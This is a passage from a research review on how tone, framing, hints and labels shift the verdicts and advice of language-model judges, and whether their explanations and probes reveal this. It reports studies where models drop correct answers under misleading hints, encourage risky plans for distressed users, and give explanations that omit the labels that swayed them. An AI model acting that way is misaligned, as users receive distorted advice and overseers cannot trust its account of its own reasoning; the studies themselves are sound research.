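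In the first vignette, a student lends a classmate an iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. The models rated the student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad. People in an earlier study showed a difference of 0.5. In a discrimination case, the models awarded employees 1.6 to 3.1 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, while people awarded 3 times as much. When a doctor and a receptionist had embezzled money, the difference in their prison sentences ranged from three months longer for the receptionist to about a year longer for the doctor.

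None of these manipulations changed the tone either, and some may also have changed facts that matter. Employees of a prestigious company probably earn more, so they may have lost more pay through discrimination. A doctor who steals from patients may have abused a greater trust than a receptionist who does the same. The larger awards and sentences might still be biased, but we can't tell unless the vignettes state the salaries and duties.

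Liu also reports that people rated an assault victim less favorably if the victim had consented to intimacy earlier in the evening, but the models did not. Only the two versions of GPT-5 gave usable ratings both for that victim and for one who had never consented. All of those averages were 9 out of 9, so the scale had no room to show a more favorable judgment of either victim. As in the mortgage case, the lack of a difference could be due to the test rather than the model.

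### Rules, discretion and tone

| Test | What changed | Type of feature | Did a rule fix the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Paradox of Robustness*, main experiment | Emotional or neutral passage | Tone under the stated rules | Yes | Negligible on average |
| Same, "substantial progress" case | Emotional or neutral passage | Tone under the stated rules | No | Large shifts in two of eight models |
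| Posner and Saran, GPT-4o | Defendant's nationality, biography and attitude | Facts and identity | Partly | No effect of sympathy |
| *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 | Which party was sympathetic | Probably facts | Yes | Every answer legally correct |
| Wu | Defendant's statement present or absent | Tone and facts together | No | Milder in 5 models, harsher in 15 |
| Liu | Harm to a victim, or someone's prestige | Facts and identity | No | Often large, but varied by model |

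The null results mostly come from decisions in which a rule fixed the answer, and the positive ones from decisions that required discretion. Clear rules may well protect AI judges from emotional wording, but the two groups of studies also differ in other ways that could each explain some of the contrast. Apart from the grade appeal, the positive results come from tests that changed facts or identity. In these tests, the models often had to give an amount or a degree of guilt instead of a yes or no, and in Wu's they were told to act like ordinary citizens with political opinions.

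GPT-4o ignored changes in facts and identity in the war-crimes appeal, which rules out the explanation that models ignore tone but always respond to a person's circumstances. The "substantial progress" grade appeal used the same kind of emotional text, official's role and yes-or-no format as the main experiment, yet two models' answers shifted a great deal. This suggests that discretion is the explanation. Both results are limited evidence, because each comes from a single case, and the grade appeal had only about 20 answers per model in each condition.

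A direct test would keep the texts the same and change only the rule. The company with the incident reports could give its AI judge the same calm and alarmed reports under two policies, in separate calls. The first policy would be to escalate every report in which customers' bank details were exposed, and the second to escalate every "serious" incident. If alarm changed the verdicts only under the second policy, the explicit rule would explain why it had no such effect under the first. Collecting probabilities as well as verdicts would show whether alarm still influenced the judge under the first policy, but too weakly to change its decision.

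## Results for open-ended evaluation and advice

There is no rule for deciding whether someone should put $8,000 of savings into a friend's start-up, or how good a scientific paper is. Language models regularly answer such questions, and in most published tests their answers changed with the wording or context. These results are harder to interpret than the loan and triage cases because, without a rule, it is often unclear whether a cue is tone or substance, and few of the tests also changed a fact for comparison.

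### Advice about risky decisions

The start-up is one of 240 scenarios that Zhang and colleagues used to compare gain and loss wording in advice about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each prompt gave either the probability of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%) or the matching probability that it would not happen, while the decision and all other details stayed fixed. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

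The advice changed in 32.4% of cases. In 92% of these, the loss wording moved it one step towards caution, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". Only 0.6% of all cases switched between "yes" and "no". The share of changed answers ranged from 22% in Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% in GPT-4o-mini. In a follow-up with three models, answers differed 34% of the time between the two wordings and 7% of the time when the same wording was repeated, so noise explains only a small part of the effect.

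The follow-up also tested two remedies. Telling the models to go by the underlying probabilities, however the prompt phrased them, reduced the changes from 34% to 23%. Stating both probabilities made the gain and loss versions identical and reduced the changes to 7%, which is noise between repeats. A company that controls its input form could state both probabilities, but this doesn't make the models less sensitive to wording.

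The four probability levels could have served as a positive control, since an adviser should recommend an investment more often at 80% than at 20%. Zhang and colleagues report how the framing effect varied with the probability, but not how the advice varied with it. We therefore can't tell whether the loss wording affected the advice as much as a 5-point drop in the chance of success or as much as a 40-point drop.

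Distress moved advice in the opposite direction, towards encouragement. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked six commercial models to approve a premature decision. One user wants to quit an office job to write full time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. Another wants to borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop, and a third wants to emigrate without a job or visa plan. In the neutral version, the user gives the facts over several turns. The distressed version has the same facts and number of turns but adds burnout, loneliness and desperation. Both versions end with the user demanding reassurance ("Just tell me it'll be fine").

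An AI judge scored how strongly each model endorsed the decision, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Neutral | Distressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |
| Average | 18.6 | 31.5 | +12.9 |

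The 95% interval for the average change is 6.1 to 19.7, but this assumes the conversations are independent, and they come from only three scenarios. Even with a distressed user, five of the six models scored below 50, so higher "endorsement" scores here mostly mean weaker discouragement.

The scoring may have counted kindness as endorsement. The AI judge rated eight items from 0 to 4. Encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone raised the score, and four kinds of warning lowered it. One step on one item was worth about 3 points. If a model responded to distress with praise and supportive tone each rated two steps higher, and kept every warning, its score would rise by 12.5 points, nearly the whole average effect. Many people would consider that a better reply. Separate results for the warnings would show whether the advice itself became softer.

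The AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was one of the six models under test, so Shin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score everything again. The effect was then 13.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the six, but the agreement between the two judges makes favouritism by one of them an unlikely explanation. Rescoring doesn't rule out a problem with the rubric, because a second judge that also counts kindness as endorsement will find the same effect. Two of the researchers also scored 72 replies. Their rankings broadly matched the AI judge's, but their scores were about 24 points higher, so the absolute numbers mean little.

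The distressed text is also at least a contested cue, because a user who says "I really don't think I can hold on" has told the adviser something about how hard it is to stay in the job. Every scenario has weak evidence, so the study has no positive control, such as a writer with three years of savings and a steady income from readers. Without one, we can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.8 judged the plans on their merits or discourages everyone who wants to quit a job.

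In the first round of data collection, many replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro were cut off and some from GPT-5.5 were empty, which made both models look resistant to distress. The apparent resistance disappeared when Shin and colleagues collected the replies again.

### A steady forecast and a moving recommendation

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, measured forecasts and choices in the same experiment. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026), played an investment game. A bond always paid $3, while a stock either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying and a bad one had a 25% chance, and the model had to work out which kind it was dealing with from the results of six rounds. Before each choice, the model saw a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories the picture brought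 to mind. The instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment. At the end of each round, the model estimated the probability that the stock was good.

Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by how pleasant human volunteers found them. Each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplied this by ten to get the headline figure of 16.8 points, but the top and bottom groups are only nine steps apart, so the difference between them is 15.1 points. The stated probability that the stock was good rose by only 0.03 points per step, which is indistinguishable from zero.

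This experiment has good positive controls. The correct probability follows from the payoffs by Bayes' rule, and the models' estimates tracked it closely. When a model's estimate was 10 points higher, the model was about 10 points more likely to choose the stock next time. Going from the grimmest pictures to the most pleasant ones therefore affected choices about as much as a 15-point rise in the estimated probability. None of the other studies allows such a direct comparison between an irrelevant cue and a relevant one.

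The same split could easily occur with the incident forecaster. Suppose it gives a calm and an alarmed report the same 40% chance of confirmed harm, but recommends waking the on-call team only for the alarmed one. A test that collected only probabilities would miss this effect of tone. That matters if staff act on the recommendation, but not if the company applies its own threshold to the probability. Collecting both outputs, in separate calls, is safest. Instructing a model to be consistent may not be enough. When Zheng instructed the models to use their stated probability as the only input, their choices still departed from it.

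How steady the forecasts are depends partly on the order of the questions. In the main experiment, the models gave their forecasts after they had chosen and seen the result, so other information came between the picture and the forecast. When Zheng asked for the forecast straight after the picture, it rose by 0.38 points per step, or 3.4 points from the bottom group to the top.

The models also invested poorly when they saw no pictures. If p is the probability that the stock is good, its average payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only when p is above 0.8. The models bought the stock far more often than this rule justifies. The pictures changed the models' choices, but they do not fully explain the gap between forecasts and choices.

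The average also combines model generations that differed greatly. In the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, each step added 2.44 points, or about 22 from the lowest step to the highest. In the three GPT-5.4 models, each step added about 0.3 points, or less than 3 over the same range. The headline result therefore mostly reflects models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Telling discernment from compliance

A model that doesn't follow a misleading hint may have detected the error, or it may ignore all hints. To find out which, researchers must also give it correct hints. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, did this with 3,000 two-option questions, 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral. They added hints such as "leading experts definitively state that Option B is the only correct answer". The five factors were the type of question, whether the hint cited experts or a majority, its strength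 (three levels), whether it was correct, and the system prompt (three versions). Testing nine models produced 972,000 responses.

These notes are source labels, with no emotional tone. The results below are for the strongest notes and the ordinary system prompt.

| Model | Factual: right answers abandoned | Factual: wrong answers corrected | Moral: right answers abandoned | Moral: wrong answers corrected |
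|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4% | 48.3% | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3% | 21.7% | 43.4% | 44.5% |
| Average of nine models | 31.8% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

On factual questions, GPT-4o followed misleading notes 6.4% of the time and correct notes three times as often. A test with only misleading notes would have made GPT-4o look impressively resistant, but could not have shown that it was still open to correction. Three of the nine models, including Qwen3-14B, followed misleading notes more often than correct ones, which the averages don't show.

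On moral questions, the models dropped right and wrong first answers at almost the same rate when a note recommended the other answer. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models lose the ability to tell good notes from bad ones when the question is moral. But before the models saw any note, their answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3% of the time, which is chance. If the answers are unrelated to the labels, they are sorted into right and wrong at random, and that alone would make the two rates equal.

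GPT-4o did no better than chance on these questions, which is strange. Even when at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, the answers matched the labels only 51% of the time. Some labels or answer options may have been scrambled, or the models may share a bias, such as favouring one option. Either way, the moral half of the study has no working positive control, so it can't show whether models can tell good moral advice from bad. It does show that many models readily drop a moral answer when a note cites experts or a majority.

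In the factual half, Kim and Flanigan tried a system prompt that told the models not to conform to outside opinion without evidence. On average, this raised the ratio of helpful to harmful changes from 1.59 to 1.95. A prompt that asked the models to first give one or two sentences of reasoning increased the share of right answers they abandoned from 32% to 47%.

### Confidence that changes the claim

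People can also influence a judge by sounding confident. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in both a confident and a hedged style, and told it not to change the science. Six AI reviewers then rated every version from 1 to 10, one at a time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%, so hedging lowered its acceptance rate by 18 points. In another pair of rewrites, one version sounded more like a native speaker's English than the other. Its verdict differed between these two versions for 16% of papers, but about equally often in each direction. Hedging lowered GPT-5.5's acceptance rate by less than 5 points. It lowered Gemma3's average rating by half a point, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but changed hardly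 any of Gemma3's verdicts because Gemma3 rated nearly every paper well above the threshold.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that their test could detect a bias by telling some reviewers to give weight to style. With that instruction, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-sounding version 6.8 times as often as the other. This was not a positive control for substance, because they did not vary the quality of the science. But there is some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responds to substance. Given one paper that the conference accepted and one it rejected, both in their original wording, it would rate the accepted one higher about 71% of the time.

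The results fit a penalty for hedging better than they fit the paper's conclusion that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric. Hedged versions scored lower than the originals with all six reviewers, while confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. The hedged versions also departed further from the originals, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

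Hedging on that scale can weaken the claims themselves. In a sample rewrite of the study's own introduction, the method changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content in the confident version, but "while seeking to preserve" it in the hedged one. The hedged wording leaves open that the method may not have preserved the content. Authors usually know better than reviewers how well their work went, so a reviewer who rates the hedged version slightly lower is not obviously making a mistake.

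*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't* (Bardol, 2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4 in three tones, and the wording changed the task even more. The neutral version of one question asks whether coffee improves concentration. The "positive" version is "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration, isn't it?" and the "negative" one is "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" The last two reveal what the user believes, so an effect could be a response to that belief instead of the emotion.

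GPT-4 answered each version once and then rated its own answer as affirmative, negative or neutral. It rated 35% of its answers to negative prompts as affirmative, compared with 15% for neutral prompts, which Bardol interprets as the model cheering up a gloomy user. But an affirmative answer to the doubting question about coffee means that coffee probably doesn't help, so some of the apparent cheerfulness may be agreement with the user's doubts. Bardol also reports that the effect vanished on sensitive topics, although in the paper's breakdown GPT-4 gave negative answers to 67% of the negative prompts on those topics and to none of the positive ones.

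A cleaner test would keep the question's wording the same and put the emotion in a separate sentence, such as "I've had an awful morning." With several answers to each version and a separate judge, 52 questions would be a reasonable start.

### Where the results conflict

| Study | Cue | Could the cue carry relevant facts? | Output | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gain or loss wording | Only through the user's choice of words | Advice | Not reported |
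| Shin and colleagues | Distress | Yes, about the cost of staying | AI-scored endorsement | No |
| Zheng | Pictures | No | Choice and probability | Yes |
| Kim and Flanigan | Expert or majority endorsement | Yes, if the note is credible | Choice of two answers | Only for factual questions |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Hedging | Yes, about the strength of the claims | Rating and verdict | Partial |
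| Bardol | Leading questions | The question itself changes | Self-rated answer | No |

Unpleasant pictures made models more careful with money in Zheng's game, but in Shin and colleagues' study, models gave unhappy users more encouragement to take risks. This is probably because Shin and colleagues' users were asking for approval, so sympathy favored encouraging the risk while caution favored discouraging it. Nobody in Zheng's game wanted the model to buy the stock, so there was no such conflict. The effect of negative emotion can't be predicted without knowing whose emotion it is and what that person wants.

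GPT-5.4-mini also looks different in the two studies. As a group, the three GPT-5.4 models hardly responded to the pictures, but distress raised GPT-5.4-mini's endorsement score by 10 points. The model may have learned to ignore material that the instructions call irrelevant, and Shin and colleagues gave no such instruction. The rubric's points for kindness could also explain the difference.

Models seem somewhat less easily swayed when the facts are clear, as in Chun and Elkins's rule-governed cases. In Zheng's game, the pictures had nearly three times as much effect when a model's confidence was low. On factual questions, Kim and Flanigan's models abandoned 19% of the right answers they had given a probability above 90%, and 58% of those they had given a probability below 50%. But neither study varied confidence experimentally, and some models may be both less confident and more suggestible.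 In the gain and loss study, the effect on the models' risk ratings was largest at a 20% chance of success, not near 50%, where the decision might seem most uncertain.

Ratings and choices differ partly because a small change in a rating can push a verdict across a threshold. The hedging that changed so many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts lowered its average rating by only 0.4 points out of 10. Thresholds can't explain Zheng's result, because the stated probabilities in the main experiment did not change. Forecasts are not always so steady, however. The models in the study of the war in Ukraine changed their forecasts when they read the news, though the news contained facts as well as tone.

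Cues with no emotional content can affect verdicts just as much. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that presenting the material in another language changed 10.7% to 14.4% of AI judges' verdicts, but the judges showed no general preference for English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy also fell from 79% in English to 73% in Chinese, so some of those changes may come from weaker reading comprehension.

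A model's susceptibility to one cue is a poor guide to its susceptibility to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the steadiest of the seven models when the wording changed between gains and losses, and it never switched between "yes" and "no". Yet hedging lowered its acceptance rate more than any other reviewer's, and it ranked third of six in its response to distress. A company choosing a model to forecast incidents would learn little from any of these rankings about how the model would treat a report written in an alarmed tone.

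## Checking the AI's explanations and internal states against its weights

Researchers use vignettes to test whether alarmed wording affects a model's forecasts, whereas its explanations and internal states are evidence about different questions. Asking the model about the effect of wording would be much quicker than writing hundreds of vignettes, and many AI judges already give reasons with their verdicts. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also examine its internal computations.

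### Identification, influence and acknowledgment

Alarmed wording adds 8 points on average to the incident forecaster's estimates. Suppose the researcher also shows it a calm and an alarmed report in a separate call, and it correctly identifies the more upset writer every time. Yet when it explains a forecast for an alarmed report, it cites only the bank details and the missing permission, and leaves out the tone.

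| Question | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model identify the cue? | Ask about the cue directly, in a separate call | Whether the cue affects the judgment |
| Does the cue move the judgment? | Change only the cue and compare the judgments | Whether a model that doesn't respond missed the cue or disregarded it |
| Does the explanation mention the cue? | Count the explanations that refer to it | Whether the cue had any effect |

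A model that identifies alarm perfectly might use that ability to discount the alarm. A model might also give higher estimates for longer reports even if it cannot identify their length. An explanation can mention a writer's tone simply because the tone is noticeable. Questions about tone and requests for forecasts have to go in separate calls, because a model that has just answered a question about tone may correct for tone in its next forecast.

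### The cue-utilization benchmark

*What Counts as Evidence?*, released in October 2026, tests identification and influence separately in 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In its main test, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. In one call, the model says which source has the better record (identification). In two others, it chooses between the sources' answers, first with these histories and then with the histories swapped (influence). These are some of the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

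| Model | Recognised the better record | Change in choices after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B nearly always recognised the more reliable source, but swapping the sources' records did not change its choices. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice after every swap. The benchmark doesn't mark either choice as correct, but GPT-6 Sol's behaviour is easier to defend. If exactly one of the two sources' answers is true and we take the records at face value, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of the source with the better record.

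The scenarios hold the other evidence fixed, so even a slight preference for the better source could determine every choice. GPT-6 Sol's 100-point effect therefore doesn't show that it weighs source history heavily. The histories may also have influenced Qwen3.8-27B, despite its zero effect. It ran with no randomness and no written reasoning, so swapping the histories could have shifted its probabilities without changing a choice. The commercial models ran on their providers' own settings, which may have allowed some of them to reason first, and that difference could explain part of the contrast in results.

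The recognition score also overstates Qwen3.8-27B's grasp of the sources' records. When both sources had the same record, it identified the tie in at most 3% of cases, compared with 99% for GPT-6 Sol. In another test, it gave both sources' exact counts correctly only 36% of the time. An identification test therefore needs cases where the right answer is "neither".

Measuring ordinary accuracy would have shown none of this, because all six models in the table were correct about 97% to 100% of the time when a trusted record settled the matter.

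### Restating the facts and adding a principle

The same study tested whether three older Qwen models would use what they could already identify if each scenario included extra material that added no evidence. This table shows how much swapping the histories then changed the two larger models' choices, in percentage points.

| Material added | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
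| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a principle for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the source histories affect the models' answers, perhaps because it put them closer to the question. Organising the facts by source added little. The principle for weighing evidence, which favoured neither answer, produced the largest gain. The models could evidently give source history more weight, but hadn't done so without prompting.

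The changes were not confined to source history. In Qwen3.5-27B, irrelevant text alone cut the effect of the order of the reports from 41.8 points to 16.0. Without that control, the restated facts would have received credit for the whole improvement in resistance to order. The principle also reduced the same model's response to when an event happened by 11.8 points. In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the histories never mattered by more than 0.6 points, but the principle made it respond more to whether two reports came from separate observations. Anyone who edits a judge's instructions to correct one weight should therefore measure the others again. (Qwen3.8-27B, the model with the zero, was not in this experiment.)

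### Explanations that leave out the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* compares how much labels influence judges' choices with how often the judges acknowledge those labels. Its judges chose between two labelled responses and gave a short reason for each choice. They judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts under each arrangement of the labels. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of reasons that explicitly refer to the label, averaged over both arrangements.

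| Label | Judge | Task | Shift towards the favoured label (points) | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Creative | 29 | 5% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Creative | 74 | 13% |
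| Human or AI author | Gemma 3 27B | Creative | 45 | 1.5% |

Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 18 points on the factual task and 23 on the creative one. The average acknowledgment rates were 10% on the factual task and 2% on the creative one. All six judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

A low acknowledgment rate can occur without concealment, because many verdicts would have been the same without the label. Even when swapping the labels flips a verdict, the label may have decided only one of the two verdicts. GPT-4o's 30-point shift means that at least 30 of the 100 pairs flipped, so labels decided at least 30 of the 200 verdicts. A fully candid judge would therefore have mentioned the label in at least 15% of its reasons, but GPT-4o never did. For a 2-point shift, the minimum would be 1%, so a rate of zero would be very weak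 evidence of concealment.

Ethnicity labels show the opposite mismatch. On the factual task, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its reasons, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have worried about ethnicity and missed GPT-4o's preference for recent answers. The small shift doesn't quite prove that ethnicity had no effect, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the paper's tables. The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but the tables give the net difference in how often the judge selects a response.

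The prompt also made the judges unlikely to acknowledge the labels. It told them to consider correctness and clarity, and to state their choice before the reason. A reason written after the verdict can't have helped to produce it, and a judge that has to say why a response is better will naturally talk about the response. The results show that these short justifications are a poor record of what influenced the verdict. Reasoning written before the verdict might mention the labels more often.

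### Rationalised verdicts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call an explanation rationalised if it sounds convincing but cites features that did not cause the verdict. The real causes are hard to observe, so they test something more modest, which they call cue invariance. If the texts stay the same and only an irrelevant cue changes, both the verdict and the measurable properties of the explanation should stay the same. They use five conditions:

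- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: the labels are correct.
- Flip: the labels are swapped.
- Placebo: the labels are credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge sees swapped labels, decides, and then sees the correct ones.

A judge can pass this test and still give false explanations, as long as they are equally false in every condition. Tapwal and colleagues accept this and treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient.

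They tested five small open models on pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases by the same language model. With no labels, the judges chose each summary about half the time. When the labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method, three of the five judges chose the "language model" summary 1,000 times out of 1,000. Swapping the labels should have reversed this preference if the judges were following them, but Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B still chose the same summary every time, and the other three still mostly preferred it. The judges seem to have reacted to the presence of labels, or to something else about the prompt, rather than to what the labels said.

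The evidence on explanations has a similar problem. The study reports that adding labels changed the explanations by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), even when the verdict stayed the same. By the study's formula, any value above 0.5 means the two explanations have a negative similarity score. That is hardly plausible for two explanations of the same choice, so the calculation probably contains an error.

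One of the tests did concern tone. Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one summary to sound more assertive, without changing its facts. With an ordinary prompt, this moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the assertive summary. Telling the judges to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made the effect larger, at 8% to 14%. (A request for reasoning also backfired in Kim and Flanigan's study of misleading hints.)

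Under the proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It must then score the summaries from these notes alone, without adding to them, and the total scores decide the verdict. With this method, the assertive rewrite changed at most 2% of verdicts. Revealing the correct labels after the judge had seen swapped ones changed 5% to 22% of verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the ordinary prompt.

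Much of this stability comes from ties. With no labels, the procedure produced a tie for 82% to 94% of the pairs. These ties were mostly right, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But near-identical pairs can't show whether the procedure still lets the judge notice when one summary is clearly better. A positive control, with pairs that clearly differ in quality, would test this. The study also gives no confidence intervals, so the remedy is promising but should be tested on the judge in question.

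### Reported weights in people and models

People's explanations of their own judgments are also unreliable. In policy-capturing studies, the weights people report agree only partly with the weights estimated from their judgments by regression. To explain this, Chen and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people explain their judgments with plausible theories about what should have mattered. These explanations are accurate when the theory happens to be right.

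In Chen and colleagues' study, participants who had given a quality of AI answers higher priority did not, on average, give ratings that depended detectably more on the text measure meant to capture it. But they did give higher ratings to answers from models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. So whether people seemed to know their own priorities depended on how the researchers measured the qualities.

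Participants' reasons for particular choices followed the same pattern. When they said they had chosen an answer for a quality such as factuality, this was closely related to how much of that quality they thought the answer had (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely related to the corresponding text measure (0.013). Longer answers seemed more factual to them, so a participant could sincerely give factuality as the reason when the answer seemed factual because of its length.

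An AI judge's explanation could be incomplete in the same way. If the forecaster says it gave a high estimate because the incident was severe, that may be a fair summary of its assessment, but it would leave out that the word "agonising" helped make the incident look severe. More concrete questions may help. In Chen and colleagues' data, requests for shorter or longer answers did track how much weight participants gave to length, even when the requests came from earlier conversations.

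Researchers have also compared reported and captured weights in language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices according to random weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that each simulated decision-maker had five weights between −100 and 100. The models learned from 5,000 example choices and never saw the weights. Regressions on new choices recovered weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. After further training on examples of accurate self-report, the weights the models reported in new domains had correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. Untrained models could not guess the weights, so the accurate reports did not come from common sense.

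*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also compares intended, captured and reported weights. It collects choices and reports in separate contexts, so a model can't work out its weights by looking back at its choices. However, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out, a model might still report accurately by recalling a fact about its preferences that it learned in training, without observing its own decision process. The model could easily lack such a fact for a cue it wasn't trained on.

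The wider evidence is mixed, according to a survey in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In a third, which is closer to the subject of tone, the researcher added the internal pattern for text in capital letters to a model's activations, and in some trials the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

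The correlation between reported and captured weights can also be high when the forecaster misreports the cue being tested. Suppose it reports that exposure adds 35 points, unauthorised access 20, slow containment 15 and alarm nothing, while the measured averages are 30, 15, 10 and 8. The two lists have a correlation of 0.92, even though the forecaster reported no effect for alarm, the cue being tested, and the measured effect was 8 points.

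### Probes and the two-stage lens

A researcher can only infer from a human judge's judgments how the judge processed the cues, but can look at the steps in between when the judge is an open model. Laubrock therefore splits the judge's side of Brunswik's lens into two lenses. In the first, the model turns the cues in a text into an internal representation made up of long lists of numbers called activations. In the second, it produces an answer from that representation.

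A probe tests the first lens. It is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property of a text from the model's activations. Researchers then test it on texts it has not seen. The model's own answers show what information passes through both lenses. Laubrock compared probe results with the models' answers in six open models, before and after post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant.

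One judgment was whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The other was whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. The table converts Laubrock's sensitivity scores into the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where chance is 50%. For authorship, a pair is one AI text and one human text, ranked correctly if the AI text gets the higher "AI" score. For negated statements, a pair is one true and one false statement, ranked correctly if the true statement gets the higher "true" score.

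| Judgment | Probes | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, chat messages (six models) | 83% | 32% to 49% | 28% to 58% |
| Authorship, newspaper segments (six models) | 97% | 40% to 66% | 24% to 52% |
| Authorship, textbook summaries (six models) | over 99% | 47% to 88% | 36% to 68% |
| Negated statements, OLMo 2 | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Negated statements, Apertus 1.5 | 100% | 27% | nearly 100% |

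(The authorship figures for the probes are medians.) The models' activations contained plenty of information about authorship, but their answers reflected little of it, and some models ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the authorship answers worse on average, though not in every model or for every kind of text. It improved the answers about negated statements. OLMo 2 and Apertus represented the truth of these statements perfectly before post-training, but their answers matched it only afterwards. Two of the other models had already judged the negated statements perfectly before post-training.

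A lens-model analysis of the chat messages helps explain the scores below 50%. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in this set relied more on verbs than the human ones did. These models used cues consistently but in the wrong direction, with a matching index as low as −0.61.

A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the cue, because the probe learns its own weights from the correct labels and will find any information that a simple classifier can extract. The probes did no better than word counts on the authorship texts, so much of the information they found was already in the text. A probe may also learn something narrower than its name suggests. For example, probes trained on newspaper segments ranked the chat messages the wrong way round.

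To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change its internal states and see whether the answer changes. Laubrock did this by copying activations between versions of the same model from before and after the first stage of post-training. In the authorship task, copying the activations for the text made no difference from about the middle of the network onwards. Copying the activations for the words after the text, which contain the question, carried over much or all of the difference between the two versions' answers. In the lower layers, and for negated statements, the representation of the text sometimes contributed too. So post-training mainly changed how the models turned their representation of the text into an answer, though it also changed the representation to some extent.

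Training can easily change the readout. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to the training data of OLMo 2, the model's score on the newspaper segments rose to 94%, compared with 48% when the added labels were random. But its score on the chat messages fell to 34%, because it had learned to use features that mark AI writing in news and applied them to chats, where they are misleading.

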